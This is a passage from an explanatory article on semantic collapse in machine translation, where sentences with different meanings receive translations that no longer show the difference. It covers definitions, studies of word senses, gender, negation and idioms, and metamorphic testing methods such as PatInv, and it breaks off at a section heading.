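# Semantic Collapse in Machine Translation: Causes and Detection

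## What semantic collapse is, and how translation systems choose their words

Machine translation uses a computer to convert text from one language, the source, into another, the target. Semantic collapse happens when a system translates two source texts with different meanings into target wording that no longer shows the difference, so a reader of the translation cannot tell which meaning the writer intended. The name is not settled, and the literature uses several others for the same fault.

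In *Lost in Machine Translation*, Cohn-Gordon and Goodman (2019) translated "I cut my finger" and "I cut my finger off" into French with Google Translate and Fairseq, a freely available translation toolkit. Both systems gave "Je me suis coupé le doigt" for both sentences. The French can describe either a minor cut or an amputation, so the translation loses the difference between them. Languages differ in which distinctions they force a speaker to mark, as Cohn-Gordon and Goodman point out, but almost any language can express almost any distinction. In principle, a better translator could have kept this one in French.

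The example is also old. According to Yao (2026), in *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate*, the service used statistical methods from 2006, moved to neural networks in 2016 and now uses Google's Gemini models. The Gemini versions began arriving in December 2025, and Google presented them as an improvement on idioms and slang in particular. The finger sentences still illustrate the fault well, but they aren't evidence of how Google Translate handles them today. The product name also no longer refers to a single system. 石井 (2026), in *日本！Gemini統合「Google 翻訳」展開拡大【Android】*, reported that the Android app in Japan lets users switch between an "advanced" Gemini model and a "classic" one, so anyone who tests a translator should record which model was running.

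### A definition

Treat the translator as a function T that takes a source text x and returns a target text T(x), and write M(x) for what x means. Semantic collapse in its strictest form is then

T(x) = T(x′), although M(x) ≠ M(x′).

Mathematically, T is many-to-one, or non-injective. Software testers use the same idea to find bugs. *SemMT* (2020) explains that the testing method *PatInv*, short for "pathological invariance", rests on the principle that sentences with different meanings should not have the same translation. According to *Word Closure-Based Metamorphic Testing for Machine Translation* (2023), the tester changes the meaning of a sentence, for instance by swapping one word, and reports a violation if the output stays identical. A contrast pair is two source sentences with one small, known difference that changes the meaning. A collision occurs when both sentences receive the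 identical target string.

In the formula, x must stand for everything the system receives, including the surrounding paragraphs and any instructions. The word "bank" on its own is one input and can have only one output, but a letter about a loan and a letter about fishing that both contain "bank" are different inputs, so the word can be translated differently in each. T is a function only if the system always gives the same output for the same input. Many systems based on language models choose words partly at random, so a pair may collide in one run and not in the next.

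A bigger problem is that the absence of a collision proves little. Hauer and Kondrak (2021), in *One Sense Per Translation*, discuss the English verb "overcome", which can mean to win a victory over someone or to deal successfully with something. Italian has *battere* and *vincere*, and either verb can translate either sense. Suppose a translator uses *battere* for the victory and *vincere* for the difficulty. The two strings differ, so a program that compares them finds nothing wrong, but an Italian reader cannot tell from the verb which sense the English had and must rely on the neighbouring words. Collapse therefore covers any pair of outputs that fail to show the difference in sense, and collisions are only the cases that a computer can find by comparing strings.

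### Harmless, ambiguous and false

Many-to-one output is often harmless. "She had taken a decision" and "She had made a decision" should have the same German translation, and so should two spellings of one word. Hauer and Kondrak note that English "test" and "trial" can both become Italian *prova*, and where the two English words mean the same thing, no meaning is lost. A translator that never gave two inputs the same output would have to invent differences between such pairs. Cohn-Gordon and Goodman examined a collection of English pairs that shared a German translation and found that many had no clear difference in meaning. The definition includes the condition M(x) ≠ M(x′) to exclude these cases.

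The finger sentences are an example of ambiguous collapse. The target sentence is an acceptable translation of each source taken alone, but it loses the difference between them. Cohn-Gordon and Goodman give a milder example, in which "He is wearing glasses" and "He wears glasses" both became "Er trägt eine Brille". German can mark the difference with *jetzt* ("now"), but usually doesn't. The loss wouldn't matter in a novel, but it might matter a good deal in a witness's description of a suspect, where the man could have had glasses on at the time or could generally wear them. Ambiguous collapse is hard to catch because a bilingual reviewer who sees one sentence at a time can correctly approve both translations.

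Hauer and Kondrak used BabelNet, a large multilingual database of word senses, to check how often different senses of an English word share a translation. Among English words with at least two senses, no two senses shared a translation for 59.5% of the words in Italian, 77.4% in Polish and 75.7% in Chinese. About two in five of these English words therefore have at least one Italian translation that covers more than one sense. In an extreme case, French *ordre* translates all 15 senses that the database lists for English "order". These figures count dictionary entries, so they don't measure how often a translator picks the shared word, and researchers generally consider BabelNet's senses too finely divided. In a full sentence, the context will often make the intended sense clear even if the translator does pick the shared word.

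False collapse is worse than ambiguous collapse because the shared target sentence is wrong for at least one of the sources. The surest sign is that the sources contradict each other. If a system translates both "The gate is locked" and "The gate is unlocked" into a sentence that says the gate is locked, the second translation is grammatical but false. A contradiction between sources proves false collapse as long as the target sentence makes a definite claim on the disputed point. If the sentence is vague on that point, it is only ambiguous.

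Unrelated meanings that happen to share a spelling tend to produce false collapse. *One Homonym per Translation* (2019) proposes that such homonyms have no translations in common: the "yard" that is a unit of length becomes *iarda* in Italian, while the "yard" behind a house becomes *cortile* or *giardino*. If a translator writes *iarda* for both, the second translation is wrong. Related senses of one word, such as "memory" for a particular recollection and for the mental faculty, can share a translation (here *ricordo*), which leaves the reader with an ambiguity. The Translation Research Group's *Machine Translation* (2001) uses "bank" to show that languages are asymmetrical, because French needs *banque* for the financial sense and *rive* for the side of a river. This asymmetry leads to false collapse when a system writes *banque* every time.

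### When a mistranslated idiom counts

An idiom is a fixed phrase whose meaning does not follow from its words. *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation* (Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden, 2026) gives two Spanish translations of "That name doesn't ring a bell". A Spanish speaker would say "Ese nombre no me suena". The other version, "Ese nombre no toca una campana", is a literal translation, which means that the name does not ring a physical bell. It is a bad translation, but on its own it is not collapse, because there is no second source text for it to be confused with.

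Semantic collapse occurs when the literal and figurative uses of a phrase are translated with the same wording. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *That was the last straw, we need more*, used GPT-4 to draft sentence pairs that test for this and had human annotators check them. In one pair, a toy falls between the cracks of a wooden floor, and a request for promotion falls between the cracks in a restructuring. A system that translates both as a physical fall has produced a false collapse. The dedicated translation models in the study tended to translate idioms literally whatever the context, while the language models adapted to context much more often. Identical wording isn't always a fault, because some target languages have an idiom with the same two meanings. German *die Spitze des Eisbergs*, for example, can refer to a company's hidden problems or to actual ice, just as "the tip of the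 iceberg" can in English.

Collapse can also happen when a translator reduces different figurative phrases to one plain phrase. Marmonier and colleagues translate "He got cold feet right before the wedding" as "Él se echó atrás justo antes de la boda", roughly "he backed out", and rightly list this as the good translation. But an English sentence that simply said "he backed out" could easily get the same Spanish, which doesn't mention the groom's nerves. Whether that is harmless or ambiguous depends on whether the reader needs to know why he backed out. The literal rendering, "Él tuvo pies fríos", would have kept the two English sentences distinct, but Spanish readers would think his feet were physically cold, so distinct strings don't guarantee that the meaning survives here either.

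### Hallucination and model collapse

Hallucination is a better-known fault than semantic collapse. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), the term came into use with research on neural machine translation, where it referred to translations unrelated to the source text. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022) also distinguishes hallucinations from other errors by their detachment from the source, but notes that many are only partly detached. Everything in "Je me suis coupé le doigt" comes from the English, so it is not detached, but it leaves part of the meaning open.

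One type of hallucination, called hallucination under perturbation, is nearly the opposite of collapse. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) describes it as a slight change to the input making the translation much worse, whereas in collapse the translation stays the same despite a change that matters. Wider definitions of hallucination overlap with collapse. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) counts any translation with incorrect information, compared with the source, as an "intrinsic" hallucination, and by that definition every false collapse contains one. Ambiguous collapse mostly falls outside the definition because nothing in the output is incorrect.

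Semantic collapse is different from model collapse, which is the decline of models trained on text that earlier models generated. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) discusses this concern for multilingual language models. Model collapse develops over successive rounds of training, whereas semantic collapse can appear in a single system with a single pair of sentences.

*The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses "collapse" in a third sense. Its "translation collapse" is the loss of translation ability in a model that never saw parallel text, meaning sentences alongside their translations. Often the model did not answer in the target language. But a manual check of 100 outputs that were in proper German found a problem much closer to this report's topic. The translations kept who did what but tended to leave out how, when, why and to what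 degree. Two source texts that differ only in such details could well end up with the same German translation.

### From probabilities to a sentence

Two families of system do most of the translating. Dedicated neural translators, such as Meta's NLLB, learn from large collections of parallel text. They have an encoder, which turns the source sentence into numbers, and a decoder, which writes the target sentence from them. Large language models learn to predict the next word in huge amounts of ordinary text, and they translate because a prompt asks them to. (In both families the units are often pieces of words, which makes no difference here.)

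Both write the translation from left to right. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the source x and the words it has already written. The probability of a whole target sentence u, made of the words u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, is the product of the steps:

p(u | x) = p(u₁ | x) × p(u₂ | x, u₁) × p(u₃ | x, u₁, u₂) × …

Decoding turns these probabilities into a sentence. Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at each step. Beam search builds several candidate sentences in parallel and returns the one that scores best. Sampling draws words at random in proportion to their probability. The choice of method affects translation quality. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026) ran the same NLLB model with beam search and with sampling across 54 target languages. On an automatic error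 scale from 0 (best) to 25, beam search averaged 6.9 and sampling 13.3.

The formula includes only one source sentence, which partly explains how collapse can happen in a good model. In an invented example, a model translating "I cut my finger" gives the ambiguous French sentence a probability of 0.6 and a more explicit one 0.3. For "I cut my finger off", it gives the ambiguous sentence 0.5 and a sentence that makes the amputation plain 0.4. The word "off" changes the probabilities, but a decoder that returns the most probable sentence still gives both sources the same ambiguous translation. To address this, Cohn-Gordon and Goodman proposed a decoding method that favours wording from which a reader could recover the source.

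Current systems built on language models add several further steps. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, describe an entry to WMT, the field's yearly competition. Two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-Flash, each translate the source text and then revise their own version seven times, which makes eight candidates per model. Gemini then compares candidates two at a time, with instructions to pick the more accurate and more natural translation. Each pair is shown in both orders because models used as judges tend to favour a position. The candidate with the best win-loss record becomes the output. This takes 142 comparisons for one source text, all between translations of that text. The procedure may well select a more precise candidate if there is one in the pool, but it never checks whether the winner would serve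 equally well as a translation of a source with a different meaning.

The usual ways of judging a translation also consider one source at a time. A reference translation is a human translation that evaluators compare with the machine's output. It is less independent if it began as machine output, and WMT (2026) warns entrants to its scoring task that this year's references are machine translations that have gone through human correction or automatic selection and review. Quality estimation scores the translation against the source, without a reference. A back-translation check translates the output back into the source language and compares the result with the original.

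Of these, back-translation has the most direct connection to the definition. If T(x) = T(x′), the back-translator receives the same string for both sources. If it is deterministic, it produces the same English sentence both times, so it fails to recover at least one of the originals. A check that only compares wording can also flag harmless paraphrases, such as "She had taken a decision" coming back as "She had made a decision".

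## Choosing which distinctions to test

Any two sentences with different meanings could make a contrast pair, so testers need a way to choose. Idioms are the best-known problem, but translations of literal sentences can also lose the tense, the sex of the person described or the intended sense of an ambiguous word. Researchers have measured how often some of these losses occur, but for others testers have only examples.

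Cohn-Gordon and Goodman give the broadest list of distinctions. They examined 500 pairs of English sentences, where both sentences in each pair had the same German translation, and counted the common types of difference. The tense and modality examples here are theirs, and the other sentences are invented around word pairs they list.

| Difference | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 56 | "How he left is a mystery" / "How he left is a secret" |
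| Tense | 54 | "Others were introduced" / "Others have been introduced" |
| Adjective | 47 | "The village was unaffected" / "The village was untouched" |
| "This", "that" and other pronouns | 32 | "This is the key" / "That is the key" |
| Verb | 31 | "Problems may arise" / "Problems may emerge" |
| Modality | 16 | "Prospects for this year could be better" / "Prospects for this year might be better" |

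Modality covers words such as "could" and "might", which present something as possible, permitted or necessary. German *können* can express both ability and possibility. The six types total 236 pairs, and many of the rest were harmless.

These counts are not error rates, because the sample includes only pairs that the translator failed to keep apart. Cohn-Gordon and Goodman used Fairseq to translate short sentences into German from the Brown corpus, a collection of American English from the 1960s. They then translated the German back into English, took the two best candidates, and kept the pair if both translated into the same German sentence. The 54 tense pairs therefore don't mean that the translator loses tense 11% of the time. Calculating that rate would also require the number of tense pairs it kept apart, which the procedure discards.

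The procedure also favours near-synonyms, since two English candidates for one German sentence usually mean almost the same thing. A pair like "locked" and "unlocked" would rarely be included, so the lack of a row for negation doesn't show that negation is translated reliably. The mix of distinctions also depends on the target language. Cohn-Gordon and Goodman give a French example involving the article, in which a statement about particular animals and one about animals in general received the same translation. The table is best used as a list of distinctions that might be lost, from which a tester can write new pairs for the languages being tested.

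### Word senses

The noun, verb and adjective rows each concern two English words that share one German word. A single English word with several senses causes a related problem, which researchers have measured much more carefully. The main test is *DIBIMT* ("disambiguation biases in machine translation"), which Campolungo, Martelli and colleagues released in 2022 with 597 English sentences and five target languages. In a longer 2024 article, also called *DIBIMT*, Martelli, Perrella and colleagues extended the test to 667 sentences and eight languages: Bulgarian, Chinese, Dutch, German, Italian, Russian, Slovene and Spanish.

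Each item is a sentence with one ambiguous word, plus lists of good and bad translations of that word in each language. In "He poured a shot of whiskey", the good Italian translations include *goccio* and *bicchierino*, which can both mean a small drink. The bad ones include *sparo* (a gunshot) and *iniezione* (an injection). The sentences are usage examples from the dictionaries WordNet and Wiktionary. The first drafts of the lists came from BabelNet, a multilingual database of word senses, with translations of the intended sense on the good list and translations of the word's other senses on the bad one.

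Six annotators then corrected the drafts by hand. They threw out about 30% of the 948 candidate sentences, for example because the context didn't settle the meaning or the word was part of an idiom. They also rejected almost 60% of the translations that BabelNet had proposed as good, and added two thirds of the final good translations themselves. A tester building a similar list from a dictionary should expect to make a similar amount of corrections.

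To score a system, a program reduces the words of each translation to their dictionary forms and looks for them on the two lists. Accuracy is then

good matches / (good matches + bad matches).

A bad match is strong evidence of false collapse. If a system translates "shot" in the whiskey sentence as *sparo*, it has used the word that correctly translates "shot" in "We heard a shot". However, the test misses most ambiguous collapse because it excludes any sentence for which BabelNet listed a good translation that could also stand for another sense of the same English word. This makes the scoring clearer, but it removes cases like "overcome", for which Italian *battere* is an acceptable translation that covers two senses.

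Martelli and colleagues ran 22 systems. The table gives averages over the target languages for seven of them, in percent.

| System | Accuracy | Outputs on neither list | Wrong translations that used a more frequent sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71.1 | 25.2 | 72.6 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 69.8 | 36.6 | 75.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3 | 27.9 | 74.2 |
| DeepL | 65.7 | 15.3 | 75.6 |
| NLLB-200 (3.3B) | 57.8 | 33.4 | 77.4 |
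| Google Translate | 56.9 | 15.6 | 75.5 |
| OPUS, multilingual | 20.1 | 52.2 | 82.1 |

The last column measures bias towards frequent senses. Martelli and colleagues ranked the senses of each English word by frequency in SemCor, a hand-labelled collection of texts from the 1960s, and checked which sense each wrong translation belonged to. Averaged over all the systems, 76% of wrong translations used a sense more common than the right one, and 51% used the word's most common sense.

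Some errors would land on a more frequent sense by chance. An average item in the test concerns roughly the fifth most frequent of ten or eleven senses, so a system that picked a wrong sense at random would choose a more frequent one a bit less than half the time, and the most frequent one about one time in ten. The observed rates are well above that. The tendency is hardly weaker in the better systems. GPT-4 made far fewer mistakes than the multilingual OPUS model, but it still chose a more common sense in nearly three-quarters of the mistakes it did make. Accuracy was on average 34.5 points lower for a word's rarest senses (ninth or below) than for its most frequent one. Martelli and colleagues suspect that the cause is the balance of senses in the training text. A tester can use these results by writing pairs around the rarer sense of a common word.

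The accuracy figures are uncertain because they exclude every output that matched neither list. When annotators reviewed unmatched outputs from some of the systems and expanded the lists with the words they found, average accuracy over all systems rose by about 20 points, because many of the unmatched translations were correct. More than a third of Gemma's outputs are still unmatched, so its narrow gap to GPT-4 is unreliable.

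The systems are also old. Martelli and colleagues collected the GPT-4 translations in November 2023, and language models have since become much better at recognising word senses. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) asked 57 models to label the senses of English words. The leading models converged near 95%, where mistakes in the answer key started to determine the rankings. These results don't fully apply to DIBIMT, whose sentences are harder. Martelli and colleagues found that always guessing a word's most frequent sense scores 61% on the collection that Philippov and colleagues later corrected and used, but only 13% on the DIBIMT sentences. Labelling a sense is also a different task from translating it.

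The newer *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) translates sentences through eight sequences of languages and counts a result as a success if it scores at least 80 on MQM, a scale of translation quality. On sentences with ambiguous words, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 68.8% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 30.2%. These rates can't be compared with DIBIMT's because they are based on whole sentences after more than one translation, and an error can enter at any step. They still suggest that a high score on sense labelling doesn't justify skipping the test.

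Glossaries can themselves cause sense errors. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) gave each of 150 familiar Mandarin nouns a made-up English meaning in the prompt, such as "apple" for the word that means "programmer". Nine models, including GPT-5.5, then translated sentences that suited either the old meaning or the new one. The models used the new meaning in 85.9% of the sentences that suited it, but also in 64.3% of the sentences that suited the old one, so a sentence about a programmer's job could come out with "apple".

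Wu, Court and Elsner also ran a version in which they told the models only that the word "may mean" apple, leaving the choice to context. The models still used the new meaning in 39.4% of the sentences that suited the old one, so following the prompt does not fully explain the errors. The models kept the usual meaning somewhat more often for common words than for rare ones. Anyone whose translation system uses a glossary should therefore test each important term at least once in its everyday sense.

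### Gender

Italian often has to use the noun to show a person's sex, which English usually shows in the pronoun. In "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books", "the librarian" should become *la bibliotecaria*, or *il bibliotecario* if "she" is changed to "he". Italian normally leaves out the subject pronoun, so the noun may be the only place the reader can find this information.

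*Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025) introduced Minimal Pair Accuracy, which counts this kind of contrast pair as correct only if both translations have the right gender. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues applied it to language models with about seven billion parameters in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) and compared them with older dedicated translation systems. A later related study, *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (2026), gives the number of pairs as 1,582.

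mBART, a dedicated translator, had the best score, 38.5%. TowerInstruct, a language model tuned for translation, got 36.7%, NLLB-200 got 30.2% and Llama 2 only 13.1%. The same systems score much higher when each sentence is scored separately. TowerInstruct then got the gender right in 58.6% of sentences and Llama 2 in 48.9%. A system can get a good part of that score by always using the masculine, and Llama 2 came close to doing so, with 80.8% accuracy for men and 23.3% for women.

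Not all the failed pairs are collapses. The scoring program counts a noun as an error when it can't determine the gender, and it can also make mistakes. Some Italian nouns, such as *l'insegnante* ("the teacher"), look the same for both sexes, so a careful translator would have to show the difference elsewhere in the sentence. The 38.5% figure also doesn't represent the state of the art in 2026, because the models tested are small or old. Larger models can still get gender wrong, though. Manna and colleagues reproduce two ChatGPT translations from September 2025 in which a male housekeeper became *la governante* and a female farmer became *il contadino*.

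They also replaced "he" and "she" with "they" to find out which gender a system chooses when the gender is unspecified in the English. They call this the system's Prior Bias. This check takes little work to add to a test, and it shows which half of each pair the system is more likely to mistranslate.

### Formal address, number and negation

Italian speakers ask a friend "Dove vai?" and a stranger "Dove va?", but English uses "Where are you going?" for both. The formal and informal versions will almost always have the same English translation, so there is little point in measuring how often this happens. The tester has to decide whether the loss matters. It could matter in a police interview, where a suspect's switch from formal to informal address might show that they know the other person.

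In the other direction, the translator has to add something that the English lacks. *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (2025) studies this with Hindi and Bengali, in which pronouns and verbs can show respect for the person under discussion. A model first completes a paragraph in English and then translates its own text. The paragraphs concern fictitious people, 10,000 for each language, whose social attributes the researchers vary. English grammar doesn't require any mark of respect, so the translations show the model's own habits in choosing one. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) instead asks for a formal or informal translation. Its score is the share of outputs with the requested tone, among those that the scoring could match. Neither design measures how often a system loses a difference that was in the source, so measuring that requires a separate test.

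Translation can also erase grammatical number. Chinese nouns usually look the same in the singular and the plural, so "The surgeon removed the tumour" and "The surgeon removed the tumours" can both become 医生切除了肿瘤. Research on "number" in translation often means figures instead, as in *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models* (2025), and a test of figures won't detect the loss of a plural. Figures are worth testing too. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a Danish version of a legal exam question in which a 200-acre piece of land later becomes 200 hectares, about two and a half times the area.

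*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models, the largest with only 12 billion parameters, and found that they almost always kept the negation. The test used 350 contrast pairs in each of English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". It also included 216 longer items, made by adding a negation to sentences from a standard translation test.

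The main pairs were single clauses with one ordinary word for "not", which is close to the easiest form of negation. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors* includes a harder case, from a multiple-choice test of moral judgement. Two of the answers, "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong", both became "Ni napačno, ni napačno" in the Slovene version, so test-takers could not tell them apart. Short labels, lists and double negatives are therefore better test material than more plain sentences.

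A tester should also avoid checking negation by searching the output for "not". Nguyen and colleagues found 44 Chinese negatives that the models had translated with a word such as "unwilling", which preserves the meaning.

### A rule for choosing

These studies cover a few language pairs, and many of them test systems that few people would choose today. A tester working with other languages needs another way to list the distinctions to test, and should start with grammar. For each distinction, the tester should ask whether the source language requires speakers to mark it and whether the target language does.

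If only the source language marks a distinction, the translator can drop it and still write a good sentence, which is how ambiguous collapse arises. If only the target language marks it, as Italian does with gender in many nouns for professions, the translator must choose a form, and false collapse results when it overlooks a clue elsewhere in the text. If both languages mark the distinction, as with negation, the translator can lose it only through an outright mistake, which tends to be rarer. Vocabulary needs a separate check, and a good bilingual dictionary will show where two words or senses share a translation.

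The tester should then rank the distinctions by how much harm losing each one would do to the people who rely on the translation. Published error rates can break ties, but they shouldn't decide the order, because nobody knows a particular system's rate until the test has been run. The harm depends partly on whether the reader would notice the error. *Reducing Disambiguation Biases in NMT by Leveraging Explicit Word Sense Information* (Campolungo, Pasini and colleagues, 2022) reports that in January 2022 both Google Translate and DeepL turned "The energy comes from a distant plant" into an Italian sentence about the kind of plant that grows in soil. Most readers would notice that error, which makes it less dangerous than a false sentence that sounds reasonable.

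The choice of distinctions also depends on what existing checks already catch. *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026) used English and Greek to test five models that score how similar a sentence and its translation are in meaning. The models were generally good at spotting changed names, numbers and dates, but all five had trouble with tense and with what a pronoun refers to. If a team already uses such scores, its test pairs should concentrate on tense and pronouns.

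The table lists pairs for a hospital that wants to translate medical histories and letters to patients from English into Italian, ordered from the most serious collapse to the least serious. All the sentences are invented, and the Italian illustrates what a collapse would look like and does not come from any particular system.

| English pair | Italian that loses the difference | What could go wrong |
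|---|---|---|
| "Take the tablet with food" / "Do not take the tablet with food" | Prenda la compressa durante i pasti | The patient does the opposite of what the doctor ordered |
| "You must not stop the medicine" / "You need not stop the medicine" | Non deve sospendere il farmaco | A patient who was free to stop thinks it is forbidden |
| "She took warfarin for a year" / "She has been taking warfarin for a year" | Ha preso il warfarin per un anno | A surgeon doesn't realise that she is still on a blood thinner |
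| "Ask about the discharge from the wound" / "Ask about the discharge from the ward" | *dimissione* for both | Nobody asks about a possible infection |
| "Her grandson has haemophilia" / "Her nephew has haemophilia" | Suo nipote ha l'emofilia | The doctor looks at the wrong branch of the family |
| "The patient said he was in pain" / "The patient said she was in pain" | Il paziente ha detto di avere dolore | The record gives the wrong sex |
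| "Antibiotics cause nausea" / "The antibiotics cause nausea" | Gli antibiotici causano nausea | The reader takes a general remark for a comment on this treatment, or the reverse |

Plain negation comes first despite the near-perfect results, because a single failure could do so much harm. It needs only a modest set of pairs, with the harder constructions well represented. The second row needs more pairs. Italian *non deve* can mean either "must not" or "need not", so the translator needs a clearer phrase, such as *non è necessario*, for the second sentence. In the third row, Italian would express the continuing treatment with the present tense, "Prende il warfarin da un anno". A translation in the past tense would be wrong but fluent, so the Italian alone would not reveal the error.

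The two "discharge" sentences differ in one word that settles the meaning, and every test pair should do the same. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) deliberately uses Chinese sentences with more than one reading, and finds that models lean towards a single dominant interpretation. When the source is ambiguous, however, the tester can't count a translation with either reading as a loss of meaning.

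Even perfect recognition of word senses would not prevent the collapse in the *nipote* row, because the Italian word is a correct translation of both "grandson" and "nephew". To keep the distinction, the translator would have to write something like *il figlio di sua figlia* ("her daughter's son"), which is possible only if the text specifies whether the grandson is a son's or a daughter's child. The hospital may prefer to have a person check family histories.

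The pronoun pairs that collided in German are a low priority in Italian, which has separate words for "this" (*questo*) and "that" (*quello*). Formal address doesn't need contrast pairs, because the hospital can tell the system to use the polite *Lei* throughout and then check that it does.

The gender row ranks low because most letters go to a patient whose sex the hospital already knows. It would rank higher for case reports, which doctors read without having met the patient. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors* describes a medical exam question about a 14-year-old boy who has grown breasts. The French translation later calls him *cette patiente*, a female patient, which makes a symptom that needs explaining look like normal puberty.

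## Testing with sentence pairs that must not translate alike

Once a tester has a list of contrast pairs, a computer can do most of the remaining work by translating both sentences of each pair and checking whether the translations are identical. Nobody has to write a reference translation, and the comparison requires no knowledge of the target language.

Software engineers call this kind of check metamorphic testing. An ordinary test compares a program's output with the correct output, which is difficult for translation because most sentences have many correct translations. As *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a metamorphic test checks a relation that must hold between several outputs of any correct program. If the relation fails, the program has a fault, even if the tester doesn't know the correct output. For semantic collapse,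 the relation is that two sentences with different meanings must have different translations.

### The procedure

1. Write the pairs, or generate them with a program, changing one thing in each.
2. Discard pairs whose two sentences mean the same, and pairs with a sentence that is ungrammatical or makes no sense.
3. Translate each sentence in a separate request, with the same settings and the same surrounding text. A translator that receives both sentences together can see the contrast, which it won't see in normal use.
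4. Normalise the translations, which means removing differences that don't matter, such as extra spaces.
5. Count the pairs whose normalised translations are identical.
6. Ask a bilingual reader to inspect each collision and decide whether it is harmless, ambiguous or false.

Normalising translations before comparing them can produce false collisions. Many programs convert everything to lower case, but in German "Haben Sie Zeit?" means "Do you have time?" and "Haben sie Zeit?" means "Do they have time?" A tester who ignores capitals would count this correct pair as a collision. Removing only extra spaces and checking near-matches by eye is safer.

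The collision rate is the number of collisions divided by the number of pairs, and it needs to be calculated separately for each distinction. For example, a system that collapses 1 of 50 negation pairs and 21 of 50 tense pairs has a combined rate of 22%, but its rate is 2% for negation and 42% for tense.

Language models can now draft the pairs. For their longer test items, Nguyen and colleagues had one model pick out sentences whose main verb could sensibly be negated and write the negated versions. Another model checked that each new sentence was grammatical and that nothing else in the meaning had changed. They kept an item only if it passed in all four languages. A person should still read the pairs, because a bad pair produces a false alarm even when the translator works well.

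### PatInv, the first automated version

*Machine Translation Testing via Pathological Invariance* (Gupta, He et al., 2020) describes PatInv, a program that automates every step except the final inspection. PatInv altered 200 English sentences from CNN's politics and business coverage using two methods. One hid a word from BERT, a language model trained to fill gaps in text, and replaced it with BERT's suggestions, so that the new sentence would usually sound natural. The other deleted a word or phrase.

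PatInv then used two online dictionaries to filter out synonyms, compared word stems to filter out pairs like "say" and "said", and parsed each original and altered sentence to filter out pairs with different grammatical structures. This left about 24,000 sentences from the word-replacement version. Google Translate and Bing Microsoft Translator translated them into Hindi and Chinese, and PatInv flagged every altered sentence that had the same translation as its original.

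Two of the researchers checked each flagged pair by hand. The table gives the results for word replacement, summed across the two news topics.

| Translator and target language | Pairs flagged | Genuine | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Hindi | 131 | 84 | 64% |
| Google, Chinese | 303 | 182 | 60% |
| Bing, Hindi | 27 | 3 | 11% |
| Bing, Chinese | 338 | 183 | 54% |

In total, 452 of 799 flagged pairs were genuine, matching the average precision of 56.6% that Gupta and colleagues report. When they counted individual translations instead of pairs and included the word-deletion version, they found 308 wrong translations by Google and 223 by Bing.

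An optional filter, which discards pairs whose sentences score too high for similarity in meaning, raised the precision to 100% but left only 28 pairs. Gupta and colleagues chose the cut-off using their own labels, so precision might be lower on new sentences. More seriously for the study of collapse, a strict filter of this kind could discard many of the most important pairs. The sentences in a good contrast pair are nearly the same, and similarity scores often don't reflect the difference. *SemMT* gives an example where a well-known model rates two sentences as 93% similar although one has "at least" and the other "at most".

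One of the genuine pairs began with "The South has emerged as a hub of new auto manufacturing". PatInv changed "emerged" to "died", but the translator gave the same Chinese for both, meaning that the South had become a hub, which is wrong for the altered sentence. The researchers also marked the translation of the original as wrong, and the Chinese is indeed garbled, with a misplaced comma that attaches the word for "unions" to "the South". The pair also shows a weakness of machine-made tests, since hardly anyone would write that the South died as a hub thanks to lower manufacturing costs.

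The false alarms came from five sources:

- The altered sentence was ungrammatical or nonsensical, as in "They leaves out that the pilots were not trained".
- The new word was a synonym that the dictionaries had missed, often because of a plural or a change of tense.
- The replaced word carried little meaning. Cyber threats "aimed at" the heart of democracy became threats "posed at" it.
- The deleted word carried little meaning. PatInv therefore deleted only words and phrases of more than six characters.
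- The translator restored what PatInv had deleted. "Three later, Holmes was indicted" still came out as "three months later".

The last source is a matter of judgement. When PatInv cut "European" from "European Union", the Chinese translation still contained "European Union". The researchers counted this as an error because the shortened sentence made sense without the word. But many users would welcome a translator that repairs an obvious slip. A tester who wants to measure lost meaning should avoid pairs in which one sentence seems to contain a typing mistake.

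The checking rules also have no category for ambiguous collapse. If both sentences were well formed and differed in meaning, the researchers counted the pair as genuine and marked the original translation, the altered one or both as wrong. Under these rules, at least one of the French translations about the cut finger would have to be marked wrong. Some of the 531 translations marked wrong may therefore be cases of ambiguous collapse, which is milder.

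Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning*, reran PatInv on 1,200 English sentences translated into Chinese. Its precision was 61.0% for Google but only 37.1% for Bing. It found 2% of the translation errors in the unaltered sentences for Google and 1% for Bing, so it is a poor way to check whether a particular document has been translated correctly.

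Both companies have since replaced the systems that Gupta and colleagues tested. *Word Closure-Based Metamorphic Testing for Machine Translation* repeated the word-replacement test in February 2023 with Google, Bing and the Chinese service Youdao. It used 274 pairs from English to Chinese and 102 from Chinese to English, and found no collisions. This suggests improvement, but only weakly, because the sample was small and collisions were already rare. In 2020, fewer than one in a hundred of the altered sentences produced a genuine collision in Google's Chinese translations, so a sample of this size would have contained only a handful even if nothing had changed.

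### Reversing a sentence's polarity

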